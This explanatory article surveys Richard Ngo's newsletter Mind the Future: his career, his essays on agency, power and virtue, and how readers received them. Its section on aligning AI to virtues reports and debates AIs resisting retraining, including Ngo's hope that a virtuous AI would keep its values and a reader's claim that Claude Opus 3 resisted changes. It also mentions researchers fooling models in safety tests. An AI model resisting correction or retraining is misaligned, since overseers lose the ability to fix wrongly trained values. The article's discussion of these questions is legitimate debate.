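# Richard Ngo's newsletter Mind the Future: its themes and how readers received it

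## What is Mind the Future, and how does it differ from Ngo's earlier blog?

Mind the Future is a free Substack newsletter by Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI before going independent in November 2024. Its essays are about minds, politics and the long-run future, and AI is often only in the background. Much of the debate about them happens on LessWrong, the rationalist community's online forum. Members of that community share an interest in clear reasoning and began worrying about advanced AI long before most people did.

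Ngo assumes his readers know some terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims and values that people intend, while capabilities research makes them more able, whatever their aims. The AI safety movement consists of researchers, funders, organisations and online communities that work to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Ngo built his career inside that movement and now criticises it, though he still does safety research.

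### From DeepMind to independent research

Ngo has worked on AI safety since 2018, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He worked first at DeepMind, then joined OpenAI in 2021. He also co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which examines the alignment problem in systems built from large neural networks. By spring 2022 he was well enough known in the field for a long interview on its foundations, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022). The interview covered his report on AGI safety and his recent conversations about the difficulty of alignment with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety movement and its best-known pessimist. In his last role at OpenAI, on the governance team, Ngo forecast the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

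Ngo announced his resignation from OpenAI in a message on the company's Slack, which he then shared on X. Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team over concerns about departure from mission* quotes him as writing that there was "no single main driver". But he cited his many unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which made it harder for him to believe that his work at the company would do lasting good. That period began around the time OpenAI's board fired and then reinstated its chief executive, Sam Altman. Many safety staff also left during those months, including Ngo's boss, Miles Brundage.

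The other reason was about the company's mission of making AGI go well. The "making AGI" part seemed to him on track, but he had gradually realised how much harder it was to help with the "go well" part in a robustly positive way, especially when trying to prevent existential risks. This doubt about whether well-meant work does good applies to far more than one company. He added that the prospect of AGI is so big that it can easily make people more biased, more tribal and more likely to rationalize. The newsletter's later essays often return to that worry.

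Ngo said in the message that he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI, Transformer reported, and he asked his colleagues to handle the rising stakes with integrity. He planned to do "mostly-independent" research on AI governance and alignment and was not immediately looking for another job.

Ngo recounts in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, his thread of short posts on LessWrong, that in 2026 the research organisation Resolution offered him a senior position in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents, goals and rational choice are. He signed, then told Jesse Hoogland, one of the organisation's researchers, about his politics curriculum. He suggested running its next round before he started the job so that nobody would mistake it for Resolution's work. Resolution withdrew the offer, telling him that his publicly expressed political opinions might make it harder to hire other researchers.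 Ngo says that the curriculum prompted the decision, but that Geoffrey Irving, who had also interviewed him, was more concerned about his posts on X. This is only Ngo's side of the story, and the LessWrong users who replied disagreed about the decision. Some thought Resolution had been foolish or cowardly, while others thought the worry about recruitment was reasonable or that Ngo's attitudes were objectionable. His political writing now affects his standing as an alignment researcher.

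### The newsletter and its issues

Ngo started the newsletter at least a year before he left OpenAI. The *Futurism* page on the forum LessWrong lists one of the newsletter's essays with the date 27 October 2023 and a link to the newsletter's own site. This is the earliest issue with a confirmed date, but there may have been others before it.

In that essay, *Techno-humanism is techno-optimism for the 21st century*, Ngo answers the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He starts with early economists, whose theories were often right for their own time but wrong, sometimes disastrously, for economies with trade unions, capital markets and limited liability companies. He accepts much of Andreessen's argument but thinks techno-optimism has dated in the same way, because the power of technology itself has made the simple version obsolete over the past century.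 His alternative, techno-humanism, would put as much weight on a scientific understanding of how to use the engines of progress well as on building them.

The newsletter directory Reletter has the fullest public record of what came later. Its entry for *Mind the Future* gives the tagline "Where the world is going" and describes the newsletter as free and infrequent. The entry counts 11 issues, in an undated snapshot from about a month after the last issue below. The four most recent issues then were all from 2025. Beside each, Reletter prints two unlabelled numbers, almost certainly likes and comments on Substack.

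- "Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds and societies" was the first of the four. It concerns what holds a mind or a society together. (27 likes, 5 comments)
- "On Pessimization" followed about five months later, on how people and movements bring about the opposite of what they want. (39 likes, 4 comments)
- "Underdog bias rules everything around me" came out at about the same time, on why each side in a conflict thinks that the other is stronger. (35 likes, 4 comments)
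- "21st Century Civilization curriculum" came some two months after that. It introduces a reading course on the foundations of modern politics, which Ngo drew up with the writer Samo Burja. (26 likes, 1 comment)

That is four issues in about seven months, so "infrequent" is fair. Ngo publishes much more on LessWrong, X and the Effective Altruism Forum, so someone who read only the newsletter would miss many of his current views.

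### Set beside Thinking Complete

Ngo's older blog was called Thinking Complete. One of its posts, *Characterising utopia*, discusses what an ideal society would be like. It was posted on LessWrong on 2 January 2020, and the forum estimates its reading time at 22 minutes. One post is weak evidence about a whole blog, so it also helps to compare the newsletter with Ngo's other work from those years, particularly the safety report he discussed with Filan.

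The newsletter's first confirmed issue, the techno-humanism essay, is quite close in subject to the old blog. Like *Characterising utopia*, it is about what a good future would be and what it would take to get there. The 2025 essays are mostly about what goes wrong on the way: minds and societies divided against themselves, campaigns that backfire, and rivals who misjudge each other's strength. So the subject seems to have changed more during the newsletter's own run, between late 2023 and 2025, than in the move from one site to the other.

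His method changed more. The interview with Filan was about AI throughout and took the problem in the order a theorist would choose, starting with the nature of intelligence, then AGI in practice and how to make it safe, and finally optima and selection pressures, or what a training process tends to produce. In *Underdog bias rules everything around me*, Ngo works more like an essayist. He names a pattern, compares it with a known finding from psychology, and runs through six pairs of rivals, from government and industry to Israel and Palestine, without defending the examples in detail. Then he guesses at where the bias came from and warns that this part is "very speculative". He mentions AI only in one bracketed sentence, where he leaves the application to AI politics as an exercise for the reader.

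A drawback of this way of writing is that its claims are hard to refute. When an essay illustrates a pattern with six conflicts, a reader who rejects one example still has five to answer, whereas a chain of argument about training can fail at an identifiable step. But the essays reach people who would never read a technical report, and some of the questions they raise have no technical version.

The largest change is in how Ngo regards the AI safety movement. In 2022 he took part in its central debates, arguing with Yudkowsky over how hard the problem was. More recently, he has questioned the terms of those debates in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. (Effective altruism is the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it supplied AI safety with much of its money and many of its people.) Ngo asks whether anyone can draw a clear line between alignment research and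 capabilities research, and if not, how people can treat one as extremely good and the other as extremely bad. He told the person he was replying to that they had been closer to the right position than he had. He traces this rethinking to a post he wrote in 2024, the year he resigned, but it's hard to tell whether the rethinking led to the resignation or the reverse.

In the same comments, he says he joined effective altruism more than a decade ago and has now disengaged. He is sceptical of both its AI safety wing and its "original spirit". But he also writes that many of the AI safety movement's actions have succeeded, though many others backfired, and he compares the movement to an adolescent organism, for which the lessons may matter more than the results so far.

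As in his earlier blog, Ngo likes very general ideas, writes about the distant future, and puts a high value on openness to odd or unwelcome ideas. In a debate over whether effective altruists should have avoided topics that made people uncomfortable, he replied that nobody knew in advance which kinds of discomfort would turn out to be crucial. He worried that the early movement would have missed important causes if wider society had moderated it. That attitude helps explain why he wrote a politics curriculum that many of his colleagues in AI safety wish he hadn't.

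### How the essays reach readers

Subscribers get the issues from Substack, but most of the discussion is on LessWrong. For example, *Underdog bias rules everything around me* had 4 comments on Substack in Reletter's snapshot and more than thirty on LessWrong. LessWrong's moderators also curated the essay, which means they picked it out for a wider audience. The curator's note recommended it without claiming that Ngo was right. It called the evolutionary part interesting but speculative, and found the main value in "presenting a distinct frame" for looking at the world, which might or might not prove useful.

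Thread length is also a poor guide. About a dozen of those comments are about one reader's side question, whether Christianity taught people to glorify the weak, and the discussion moves on to Socrates, Perseus and the 300 Spartans. Other readers did address the essay's main claim.

LessWrong's scores allow a rough comparison over time. When LessWrong listed them together, *Characterising utopia* had 36 points and the techno-humanism essay had 88, with 5 comments each. Points are net votes, and established users' votes count for more, so 88 points can come from far fewer than 88 people. The scores can't be compared with Substack likes, which come from a different audience using a different system. None of these numbers measures how many people finished an essay or changed their minds. Reletter offers subscriber figures only to users who upgrade their accounts.

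Ngo also discusses his ideas on podcasts, though the episodes tend to be about him and AI rather than the newsletter. Besides the interview with Filan, he has appeared on Manifold, where the conversation ranged from his time at DeepMind to the risk of a "machine god". Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of richard ngo* also lists The Trajectory, Daniel Faggella's show about who holds power over AGI and what kind of posthuman future people should want.

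### The fiction

Ngo also writes science fiction, which he publishes on a separate site from the newsletter. His first collection, *The Gentle Romance: Stories of AI and Humanity*, came out in December 2025. According to Manifold's *Dreamers and Doomers*, its 22 stories explore what advanced AI might do to people's minds and to society. The stories share themes with the essays, but Ngo commits himself to much less in them, and a character's opinion is not evidence of his own.

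Ngo's stories have their own following. He posted "Succession" on LessWrong in December 2023, less than two months after the techno-humanism essay. On a page that lists both, the story had 158 points and 48 comments, while the essay had 88 points and 5 comments. In March 2025 the LessWrong Curated Podcast, which turns selected posts into audio, released a reading of another story, "Trojan Sky".

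## Can one theory of agency cover minds, societies and AIs?

When Ngo left OpenAI, he called a scale-free theory of intelligent agency his most fundamental research project. An agent is anything that pursues goals based on its beliefs, and a principle is scale-free if it applies equally to parts of a mind, whole people, organisations and civilizations. If such principles exist, a feuding couple, a badly run company and a misbehaving AI may have similar problems. Ngo concludes that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment.

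### Agents made of agents

A subagent is a part of a larger agent that has aims of its own, such as a faction within a state or a drive within a person. Ngo means this fairly literally. He thinks many human values belong to subagents so sophisticated that any description of one would also describe a whole person. Lower-level subagents are simpler. His examples include one for picking up a cup, which looks about a second ahead. A crude score describes its aims well enough: 1 for picking up the cup in that second, 0 for failing and −10 for knocking it over. Agents can't consist of smaller agents forever, and Ngo thinks the division stops at tasks about this simple, where planning is hard to tell from reflex.

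Ngo was working on how subagents combine before he resigned. In *Coalitional agency*, which was on LessWrong by August 2024, he treats an agent's goals as subagents that protect their own interests. The agent also wants to systematize its goals, or fit them into a simpler, more unified scheme, and the existing goals bargain over how far they will change. Outside pressure affects their bargaining positions but doesn't determine the result, so a fairly dumb subagent can keep its influence over much cleverer ones if it secured that influence early. Ngo gives the example of his childhood goals, which he says still affect his behaviour. He also points to the United States, which began as a coalition of states and has balanced their rights against central power ever since.

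The standard theory of rational choice has little room for this. It describes an ideal agent as an expected utility maximizer. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the agent picks the action whose outcomes have the highest average, weighted by probability. The agent's beliefs change as it learns, but its utility function stays the same.

Ngo doubts that goals can stay fixed while beliefs change a lot. He imagines a medieval theist whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven. The theist grows smarter and realises that souls, heaven and hell don't exist. They could drop the goal, or adapt it into something like avoiding torture while alive. But if the goal can't change, they will have to act on increasingly convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists.

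His other complaint is about merging agents. In the post just before his newsletter essay on well-foundedness, Ngo imagines that Alice and Bob each value cake in strict proportion to how much they get, and want to form a single utility maximizer. Its utility function would be a weighted average of theirs. Suppose there are C cakes, Alice gets a of them, and her utility has weight w. Then the algebra is short:

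U = w·a + (1 − w)·(C − a) = (1 − w)·C + (2w − 1)·a

If w is more than one half, U rises with every cake Alice gets, so she gets them all, and if w is less than one half, Bob gets them all. At one half, the last term vanishes and the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cake, so even a tiny incentive could lead it to give all the cake to either of them. Tossing a coin doesn't help much. The expected utility of a gamble lies between the utilities of its outcomes, so a utility maximizer never ranks the gamble above both of them, and whoever loses the toss will want to back out. Alice and Bob can't give their joint agent a lasting concern for fairness between them.

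This is Ngo's most exact argument, but it applies to fewer cases than it first appears to. Readers pointed out that a weighted average divides the cake sensibly if each extra piece is worth a little less than the last. They also noted that if Alice's utility is proportional to how much cake she gets, she should accept a gamble that gives her slightly more than double the cake half the time and none the rest of the time. Ngo agreed, but he thinks these solutions fail once the bargaining is even slightly less ideal, because people can lie about what they want and can't consider every possibility in advance.

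A reader argued that two merging agents should want a deal on the Pareto frontier, where neither can gain without the other losing, and that they would get there by becoming a utility maximizer. Ngo replied with a better argument, one that doesn't depend on odd preferences about cake. He compared the merger to a marriage. A couple could reach the frontier if one spouse made every decision and took the other's interests into account. But few people would hand over that much power, since nothing would make that spouse stay fair afterwards. So couples keep power divided, as democracies do, and accept some inefficiency.

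It also doesn't show that every capable agent is a coalition. After Ngo presented the idea at a conference, a critic replied that basic chess programs search through moves and score positions by a fixed formula, without any subagents. Ngo agreed that the two theories would converge for an agent that could plan in the real world as precisely as the chess engine Stockfish plans in chess. For agents that plan less precisely, he expects coalitions to be the better model, even for AIs well beyond human ability. An agent that can't calculate everything benefits from a subagent that objects to a clever plan on a hunch.

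Most of the theory has yet to be worked out. In *Coalitional agency* Ngo calls his ideas "speculative and vague" and lists problems he would like someone to solve. One concerns the independence axiom, a foundation of the standard theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it after mixing both in the same proportion with a third. The researcher Scott Garrabrant rejects the axiom, and Ngo would like to find a replacement that characterises coalitions. He also can't yet explain why promises between subagents would hold when later, smarter versions of the agent might badly want to break them. He suspects that symmetry helps, because an agent that breaks its past self's commitments has less reason to expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now.

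Other researchers want a similar theory. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical formalism for agents made of agents, and that the objects at each level should be of the same type. A model in which agents vote and produce a contract would not meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. *Managed vs Unmanaged Agency*, a reply to Ngo from February 2026, discusses how closely a larger agent manages its parts. It argues that close management turns subagents partly into instruments, which normally makes open-ended truth-seeking harder for them, but that selecting subagents for trustworthiness avoids this problem.

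If the programme succeeded, it would bear on an old fear in AI safety that a very intelligent AI will simplify its goals until it only wants to fill the universe with some trivial pattern. If the AI's goals formed a coalition, the other goals might have enough bargaining power to resist this simplification. Ngo also thinks safeguards could be useful even if an AI can get around them. A subagent that sides with humans could gain influence inside the AI because it could warn humans about the other subagents, even if it never does.

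### Well-foundedness

A coalition can be coherent, meaning that it acts as if it has consistent goals and beliefs, whether its members want to cooperate or someone at the top makes them. In *Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds and societies*, Ngo looks for a property that distinguishes these two kinds of coalition. He calls an agent well-founded to the extent that conflicts between its subagents don't cause conflicts within those subagents. In a well-founded company, for instance, employees can get on with their jobs while the executives fight for power. He borrows the name from set theory, where a well-founded set has a bottom element, and calls the analogy "somewhat tenuous".

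Ngo invents two countries to show what the property adds. In Holistan, one faction lives in the east and the other in the west. If they fight, they can raise armies, sign a peace treaty and separate, and neighbours on each side will still trust each other. In Fractistan, the factions live intermingled, so each city and neighbourhood has its own power struggle, and after any peace deal people still live among their former enemies. Ngo gives Rwanda, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and India before partition as real examples of countries like Fractistan.

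Ngo thinks the Second World War was more like Holistan's conflict, since it was mostly between nation-states, and that this partly explains why Europe recovered so quickly. But there were also civil wars within Yugoslavia and Greece during it. Ngo doesn't compare how such countries did afterwards with how the others did, which would be a decent test of his idea.

Repression is the example Ngo extends furthest, from individuals to states. People who repress their emotions can become more disciplined and work long hours on useful but unenjoyable things. That makes them more coherent, but often worse at enjoying themselves and understanding their own motives. Between two people, repression can look like sniping about household chores when the real trouble is a fear neither has mentioned. Talking about it might leave both feeling more respected, or it might end the relationship. At the level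 of a state, Ngo's example is North Korea, where the government follows one man and society follows the government. Dissent still exists there, and he expects that some people voice it within their families, others only in their own thoughts, and others not even there. The country is extremely coherent, but only while its expensive system of control keeps working.

Ngo thinks repression makes the average outcome worse but outcomes less variable. That is worth it when one big loss could be fatal, as for a country at risk of invasion or someone whose career wouldn't survive a show of emotion. He accepts that milder repression can do a lot of good. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has suggested that the Catholic Church's ban on cousin marriage helped the West succeed, and Ngo reads the ban as repressing kinship networks to allow cooperation on a larger scale. But he thinks people now err towards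 too much repression because they don't intuitively grasp how abundant the world has become. He even says, without offering data, that the benefits of secession would often outweigh the costs, since most countries face little risk of invasion.

One reader objected to the definition, arguing that employees should take sides in a dispute between managers if one of them is embezzling, just as the rest of the body should fight a virus that has hijacked some of its cells. Well-foundedness depends on how far a conflict spreads, whatever the conflict is about, so a company that ignores a thief could score well. Another reader worried about Ngo's example of spouses who don't use guilt to win fights, because true criticism often makes people feel guilty. Someone replied that informing a person is different from attacking them. That's fair, but the difference depends on intent, which the definition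 leaves out.

Ngo says he doesn't yet know how to define the property precisely. His rough idea for getting it without giving up coherence is for rival subagents to agree not to exploit each other's internal conflicts. Liberalism is a treaty of this sort between people with different religions and politics. Such treaties help groups coexist but don't give them much to unite around. Nationalism gives them more to unite around but excludes outsiders, and Ngo regards balancing the two as an unsolved problem.

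### Virtues as a target for AI

Virtues could restrain agents from within, somewhat as treaties do from outside. Virtue ethics is the view that ethics is first about traits of character such as honesty and courage. Ngo thinks of virtues as traits that help many agents work together and that reinforce the same traits in others. He thinks you can be a good part of a larger agent even if it's too complex for you to understand. People could sensibly trust their disgust at certain foods long before anyone knew about evolution, and he would trust the instinct towards honesty for similar reasons. Honesty is also one of his guards against pessimization, his term for bringing about the opposite of your goal.

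In *Aligning to Virtues*, Ngo applies this to AI. He held the post back for almost a year, and it was on LessWrong by 18 February 2026. Whether it also ran in the newsletter is unconfirmed.

Ngo begins with the usual options for what an AI should care about. Consequentialism judges acts by their results, so an AI with consequentialist values has a reason to gain power to bring about the results it values. That puts it in conflict with people who don't share its values, and with people who share them but disagree about how to pursue them or don't trust the AI to keep its word once it has power. He thinks this holds even if the AI's values are an average of everyone's or an attempt at moral truth.

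Fixed rules, such as never harming humans, are safer but rigid. An action that is fine for one AI might be very harmful if a million do it. People would also fight over who writes the rules and who can get the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and train the rules out of it. An obedient AI, meanwhile, will help its user do arbitrarily terrible things to everyone else, from terrorism to totalitarianism. AI companies have mostly combined these approaches, in what Ngo considers an ad hoc way.

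Ngo would want politicians with integrity, honour, kindness, a sense of duty and experience in balancing these virtues, rather than politicians who ran on any of the principles above. He suggests trying the same with AIs. Virtues apply more broadly than rules. An honest person tries to make sure you have understood, while someone who follows a rule against lying can still mislead you. Virtues may also be harder to train out of an AI. Some researchers worry that AIs will learn to protect their values from training, and Ngo hopes that a virtuous AI would protect its values when people try to train it to cause harm. Companies might then be able to release models that outsiders can retrain but can't easily misuse.

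He also argues that virtuous AIs could make good use of knowing their real situation, for example by treating an order from a president differently from one from anyone else. A reader objected that safety researchers sometimes need to fool a model to see how it behaves when it thinks it could do real damage. Ngo agreed that virtues don't solve this and toned down his wording. Another reader asked why virtues depend on context any more than other values do. Ngo then rewrote the passage to describe consequentialist values as equally flexible, so this is now an argument only against rules and obedience.

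The Gradient's essay *After Orthogonality* similarly argues that if a virtue-based form of rationality is natural and effective, many classic puzzles about AI alignment become reasons to instil it in AIs. One of Ngo's readers thought Anthropic was already doing this, because the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026 favours good values and judgment over strict rules. But the constitution also keeps some firm rules and gives priority to human oversight, which makes it closer to the mixtures Ngo criticises.

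Many readers wanted to know what the virtues require, such as whom to be kind to and what to be dutiful towards. Acting on a virtue can also do harm, as when honour has led people to kill. Ngo had argued that people who disagree about whether a politician is good will tend to agree on which virtues that politician has. A self-described consequentialist called such agreement superficial because people disagree enormously about how to apply the words. Ngo left his full account of virtue for later posts, so this objection stands for now. Another reader made a more worrying point. People share virtues partly because they need each other, and even the richest can't ignore social norms without consequences. After AGI they might be able to, and the agreement that Ngo relies on could fade.

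Somebody also has to choose the virtues, and a reader suspected that this would bring consequentialism back in. Ngo proposed a mix of deferring to the processes that produced existing virtues, letting different people put different virtues into different AIs, comparing virtues with qualities people already value, and thinking about their consequences. The last of these does let some consequentialism in. The reader pointed out that existing virtues came partly from wars and conquest. Ngo replied that such wars are "bad but not arbitrarily bad", because to some extent they move resources from dysfunctional cultures to functional ones. Asked whether AIs would then need consequentialist values too, he gave the example of love. He said that if you love someone, you naturally want things to go well for them, so you can get some of consequentialism out of love without starting from it. That's a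 reasonable answer, but it blurs the contrast between his proposal and consequentialism.

One reader thought instilling virtue in an AI was impossible because virtues only count if you choose them yourself. They argued that a smart AI would notice people trying to install a virtue. If it had integrity it would resist, and if it didn't, the virtue would be hollow. Their evidence was Claude Opus 3, an Anthropic model which they said had resisted attempts to damage its integrity. Ngo has no clear reply to this. But the same reader credited a virtuous father for some of their own character and recommended training AIs on writing by and about virtuous people, which sounds a lot like a gentler way of instilling virtue.

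The consequentialist reader also doubted that a scrupulous AI could beat one that would do whatever it takes. Ngo's point in the post that honest agents can trust each other and avoid infighting partly answers this, but they have to know who is honest. Another reader asked how virtuous AIs would cope with defectors, and thought people might need to check for honesty by looking inside the models. A historical example from a reader of *Coalitional agency* doesn't settle the question either. The reader cited the Persian and Roman empires as successful coalition builders, famously lenient towards local religions and customs, but added "if you surrendered!" in a footnote.

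Virtues can also go wrong when someone pursues them too hard, as flagellants and extreme ascetics did. The reader who gave these examples also worried that an AI could justify attacking its opponents by deciding they were dishonourable. They thought that anyone who could reliably train an AI to be virtuous could probably train it to value humanity directly, which would be better. Another reader replied that virtue seems easier to teach, since people teach it to children and even dogs. But children and dogs have instincts that an AI may not have.

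Ngo acknowledges the main drawback, which is that a virtuous AI has more leeway in its decisions, so it's harder to tell whether the training worked. He says this will be increasingly true of AIs in general, so people may as well plan for it. That answer understates the risk a bit, because he also wants the AI to hold on to its values when people try to retrain it. If the training went wrong and nobody noticed, the AI might hold on to the wrong values just as firmly. One reader thought the leeway was reason enough to prefer obedient AIs, with safeguards that don't rely on their good character, at least until alignment research has improved a great deal.

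## What do the essays say about power and where civilization is heading?

If societies are agents made of smaller agents, a lot depends on how well those smaller agents judge each other's strength. Ngo thinks people consistently underrate their own and their allies' power and overrate their enemies' power. He calls this underdog bias and considers it the most important cognitive bias for understanding modern society.

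### Underdog bias

Ngo starts from the hostile media effect, people's tendency to see news coverage as slanted against their own side. In the study he relies on, researchers showed the same video clip to pro-Palestinian and pro-Israel students. Each group tended to think the clip would make viewers more sympathetic to the other side. Sports fans often think referees are biased against their team in the same way. Ngo finds these cases striking because they leave so little room for disagreement. Everyone watches the same footage, and in sport both teams play by the same rules.

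Most conflicts leave far more room for interpretation. Suppose two people are arguing about whether big corporations have too much power. One mentions the corporations' money, talented staff and lobbyists, and the other mentions regulations, competition and public hostility. To settle it, they would have to decide whether corporations count as one group and how to weigh lobbyists against an angry public. Ngo expects bias to distort judgments like these more. You keep running into your own limits and know about the quarrels on your own side, but you see much less of your opponents' troubles and don't know who is working with them.

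Ngo describes each of his six political examples from both sides. He argues that the groups underestimate how much their opponents fear them, though he doesn't say that any of them is wrong to fear its opponents. Regulators are short of money and can't hire the most talented people, while industry can spend enormous sums on lobbying. But companies compete fiercely with each other, and they know that an official can block an acquisition. Many Republicans see Democrats in charge of the universities, the bureaucracy and the older media, while many Democrats see an Electoral College, a Senate and a Supreme Court that favour Republicans.

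Ngo's evidence only weakly supports his claim about underdog bias. Students' expectation that a clip will help their enemies doesn't show how strong they think those enemies are, and Ngo cites no study in which people estimate the power of both sides. One LessWrong reader doubted that the bias is as common as Ngo thinks, because supporters of equally matched countries or teams tend to expect their own side to win. Ngo does mention an opposite "overdog bias" as one way to understand tribalism and patriotism, but this doesn't explain when people will show one bias rather than the other.

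He also tries to explain where underdog bias came from. His best guess is that our ancestors mostly couldn't change sides, so the only sensible response to a stronger enemy was to fight harder. When people can change sides, fear might still rouse supporters, as political campaigns seem to assume when they email people about the other side's looming victory, but it could also make them give up or defect. He doubts that the bias arose because looking weak won allies. In the much poorer world where humans evolved, he thinks potential allies would have cared more about joining the winner. Now that people can choose their allies and victims get more sympathy, he suspects the bias has turned into something closer to a victim complex. He isn't confident about any of this. His advice, which doesn't depend on it, is to tell yourself that "they're just as scared of us as we are of them".

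LessWrong's moderators curated the essay, but some readers thought this advice could mislead, because two sides can be equally scared when only one of them is weak. A reader in Britain gave the public as an example of the weak side, saying that the government keeps doing the opposite of what majorities want. Another thought this proved Ngo's point, because elites have good reason to fear 50,000 angry people with pitchforks, who don't need democratic institutions to be powerful. The first reader answered that a mob can cause chaos but can't produce the complicated legislation it wants. They disagreed about which kind of power counts, and knowing that both sides are scared doesn't settle that question.

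Another reader suggested that people feel weak because they compare their position with total victory. About a quarter of the world is Muslim, but that may seem very little to a believer who thinks everyone should be. People who worry about an AI catastrophe want every serious person to share their concern, and people who think the topic is a distraction want nobody to, so each side thinks the other has too much influence. If this is right, the feeling should be strongest in movements with the largest ambitions.

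Overrating an enemy can also be prudent. One reader compared it to military logistics, where planners assume that the enemy can do more than they expect and that their own supplies will run out sooner. Another noticed that new players of the board game Risk attack too often and then learn to hold back. People who can't foresee where a fight will lead may do better if they believe they would lose it. But someone replied that evolution could have made people equally cautious by making them wait for a bigger advantage, without distorting their view of who was stronger. The same objection applies to the logistics comparison, since a general can pack extra supplies without misjudging the enemy.

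### How elites coordinate

Underdog bias makes opponents look better organised than they are, but powerful people do sometimes coordinate. Ngo explains how in two essays that ran on LessWrong in 2025, *Power Lies Trembling* and its sequel, *Elite Coordination via the Consensus of Power*. It is unconfirmed whether either also ran in the newsletter.

The first essay reviews three books, including *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh's study of military coups, which concentrates on Ghana's ten coup attempts between 1966 and 1983. Singh argues that officers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side, so what they expect from each other matters more than whom they prefer. That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. The announcement can work even if nobody believes it, as long as people think that others might. In 1978, nearly all of Ghana's senior officers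 wanted to remove President Acheampong, but it would have looked suspicious for them all to meet without him. Then Acheampong sent a general a letter criticising the military command. The general used it as a pretext for a series of meetings, the last of which ended in a bloodless coup in the president's office.

Ngo extends this to everyday opinion with Timur Kuran's idea of preference falsification, which means hiding your real views to fit in. Kuran cites a study from the 1970s in which 18% of white Americans favoured segregation but 47% believed most white Americans did. When people find out how many others agree with them, public opinion can change suddenly.

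A threshold model shows why. Let f(x) be the share of people who would wear a mask in public if they saw a share x wearing one. At each step, the share of people in masks moves from x to f(x). In Ngo's example, f(35%) is about 50%, so if 35% of people wear masks now, more soon will. The share stops changing wherever f(x) = x. If the curve's slope is less than one at that point, a small change fades. If the slope is more than one, each person who switches brings more than one other person along, and the share moves to a different resting point. So one brave person can change the outcome near a tipping point but has almost no effect elsewhere. Ngo warns that the model gives people only two options, ignores earlier steps, and treats everyone's influence as equal.

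It also can't tell you when to be brave, because other people are trying to predict you while you try to predict them. To explain bravery, Ngo turns to the third book he discusses, Kierkegaard's *Fear and Trembling*. Pragmatists back a cause only while it benefits them, and other people can tell. Someone who would back it regardless gives others someone reliable to rally around, as Ngo thinks Churchill did against Nazi Germany and Navalny did by returning to Russia. Six months later, Ngo added a postscript saying he felt hesitant about how much he had focused on popular revolt, since it doesn't ensure that the next regime will be better.

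In the second essay, he applies these ideas to people who already hold power. He borrows the phrase "consensus of power" from Ben Landau-Taylor and defines it as the norms that are common knowledge among the ruling elite, with more powerful people counting for more. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Such norms can survive even if hardly anyone likes them, because people punish violators to avoid being punished themselves.

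A consensus of power can look like a conspiracy from outside, but it has no leaders who can carry out complicated plans or whose exposure can ruin everything. It's also slow to change course, because nobody wants to go first.

The Democrats' choice of a presidential candidate in 2024 illustrates this mechanism. As Ngo tells it, leading Democrats could see that it was unwise for Joe Biden to run again, but criticising such a powerful figure alone was risky, and there was no obvious moment to do it together. Then Biden did badly in a televised debate, and everyone knew that everyone else had seen it. That pushed the party past its tipping point. The first critics made it safer for others to speak, and Biden soon lost the nomination although he tried hard to keep it. Nobody was in charge of choosing a successor, so the party settled on Kamala Harris. Other candidates might have been more electable,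 but none was prominent enough for everyone to converge on.

Ngo says that a conspiracy strong enough to remove Biden would have picked one of those others. This is the weakest step in his argument, because plotters in a hurry might also have chosen the vice president, if only to avoid a fight over the alternatives. His more modest claim, that the party could have turned this quickly without anyone directing it, is more convincing.

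The example he had most in mind was what he calls wokeness, the strongly progressive politics that spread through American institutions over the previous decade. The writer Curtis Yarvin had asked why universities and newspapers, which he called "the cathedral", behave like a single organisation when nobody runs them all. Ngo answers that it became common knowledge that leaders would give in to left-wing activists, so any one leader needed more and more courage to refuse. A reader pointed out that demands for outright communism still failed, and thought Democratic leaders had embraced social justice because it didn't threaten hard power. This objection is serious because it suggests that the interests of elites determine which demands succeed.

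Another reader said that scholars in the humanities had studied all this long ago and that Ngo was reinventing their terms. Ngo wasn't surprised but doubted that the older concepts would give him what he wanted, including ideas informed by game theory. He doesn't have a formal model yet, and he admits that he can't say precisely who belongs to the elite. This makes the theory hard to test, because both years of conformity and a sudden reversal fit it.

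Ngo advises opponents of a consensus of power to act on matters it doesn't yet cover, as Elon Musk did by buying Twitter, or to provoke overreach, as Gandhi did with the Salt March. He also warns them against treating the consensus as an organised enemy that is certain to retaliate, a mistake much like underdog bias.

Ngo bases his account of history on what gives people weight in the consensus, which for most of history was military force. Liberalism restrained that force by letting people fight with ideas instead, which gave more weight to those who could spread ideas. He thinks social media has now made social pressure so strong that it can cut whole societies off from reality. He wants a "liberalism 2.0" to restrain that pressure without starting another culture war, but left its design to later posts. He also warned that the populists pushing back against wokeness might go just as crazy,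 though one reader thought this warning came too late.

### The 21st Century Civilization curriculum

Ngo and Burja cover many of the same topics in their *21st Century Civilization curriculum*. They ask why Western countries can no longer do some things they once did well, such as building large infrastructure quickly, keeping crime low in cities and running competent bureaucracies. They also think modern elites often seem unvirtuous, and even unserious, by historical standards. In 11 weekly meetings, discussion groups cover Western culture and civilizational decay, then the managerial state, the psychology of elites, industry and money, and finally technology and "reviving virtue".

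Most of the readings in Ngo's curriculum are blog posts and essays. He allowed at most 20,000 words of main readings a week, so he turned down requests to include books. One reading, by Yudkowsky, is about whether each step of an argument is valid, and another, by Kaj Sotala, is about beliefs as emotional strategies. According to Ngo, the topics also include racial IQ differences, the feminization of academia and anti-white racism. He says the curriculum is weird in several directions and not uniformly right-wing, and mentions readings inspired by the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan and by hippie ideas about emotion. He doesn't expect it to persuade people who strongly disagree at the start, but he hopes they will see a coherent worldview in it.

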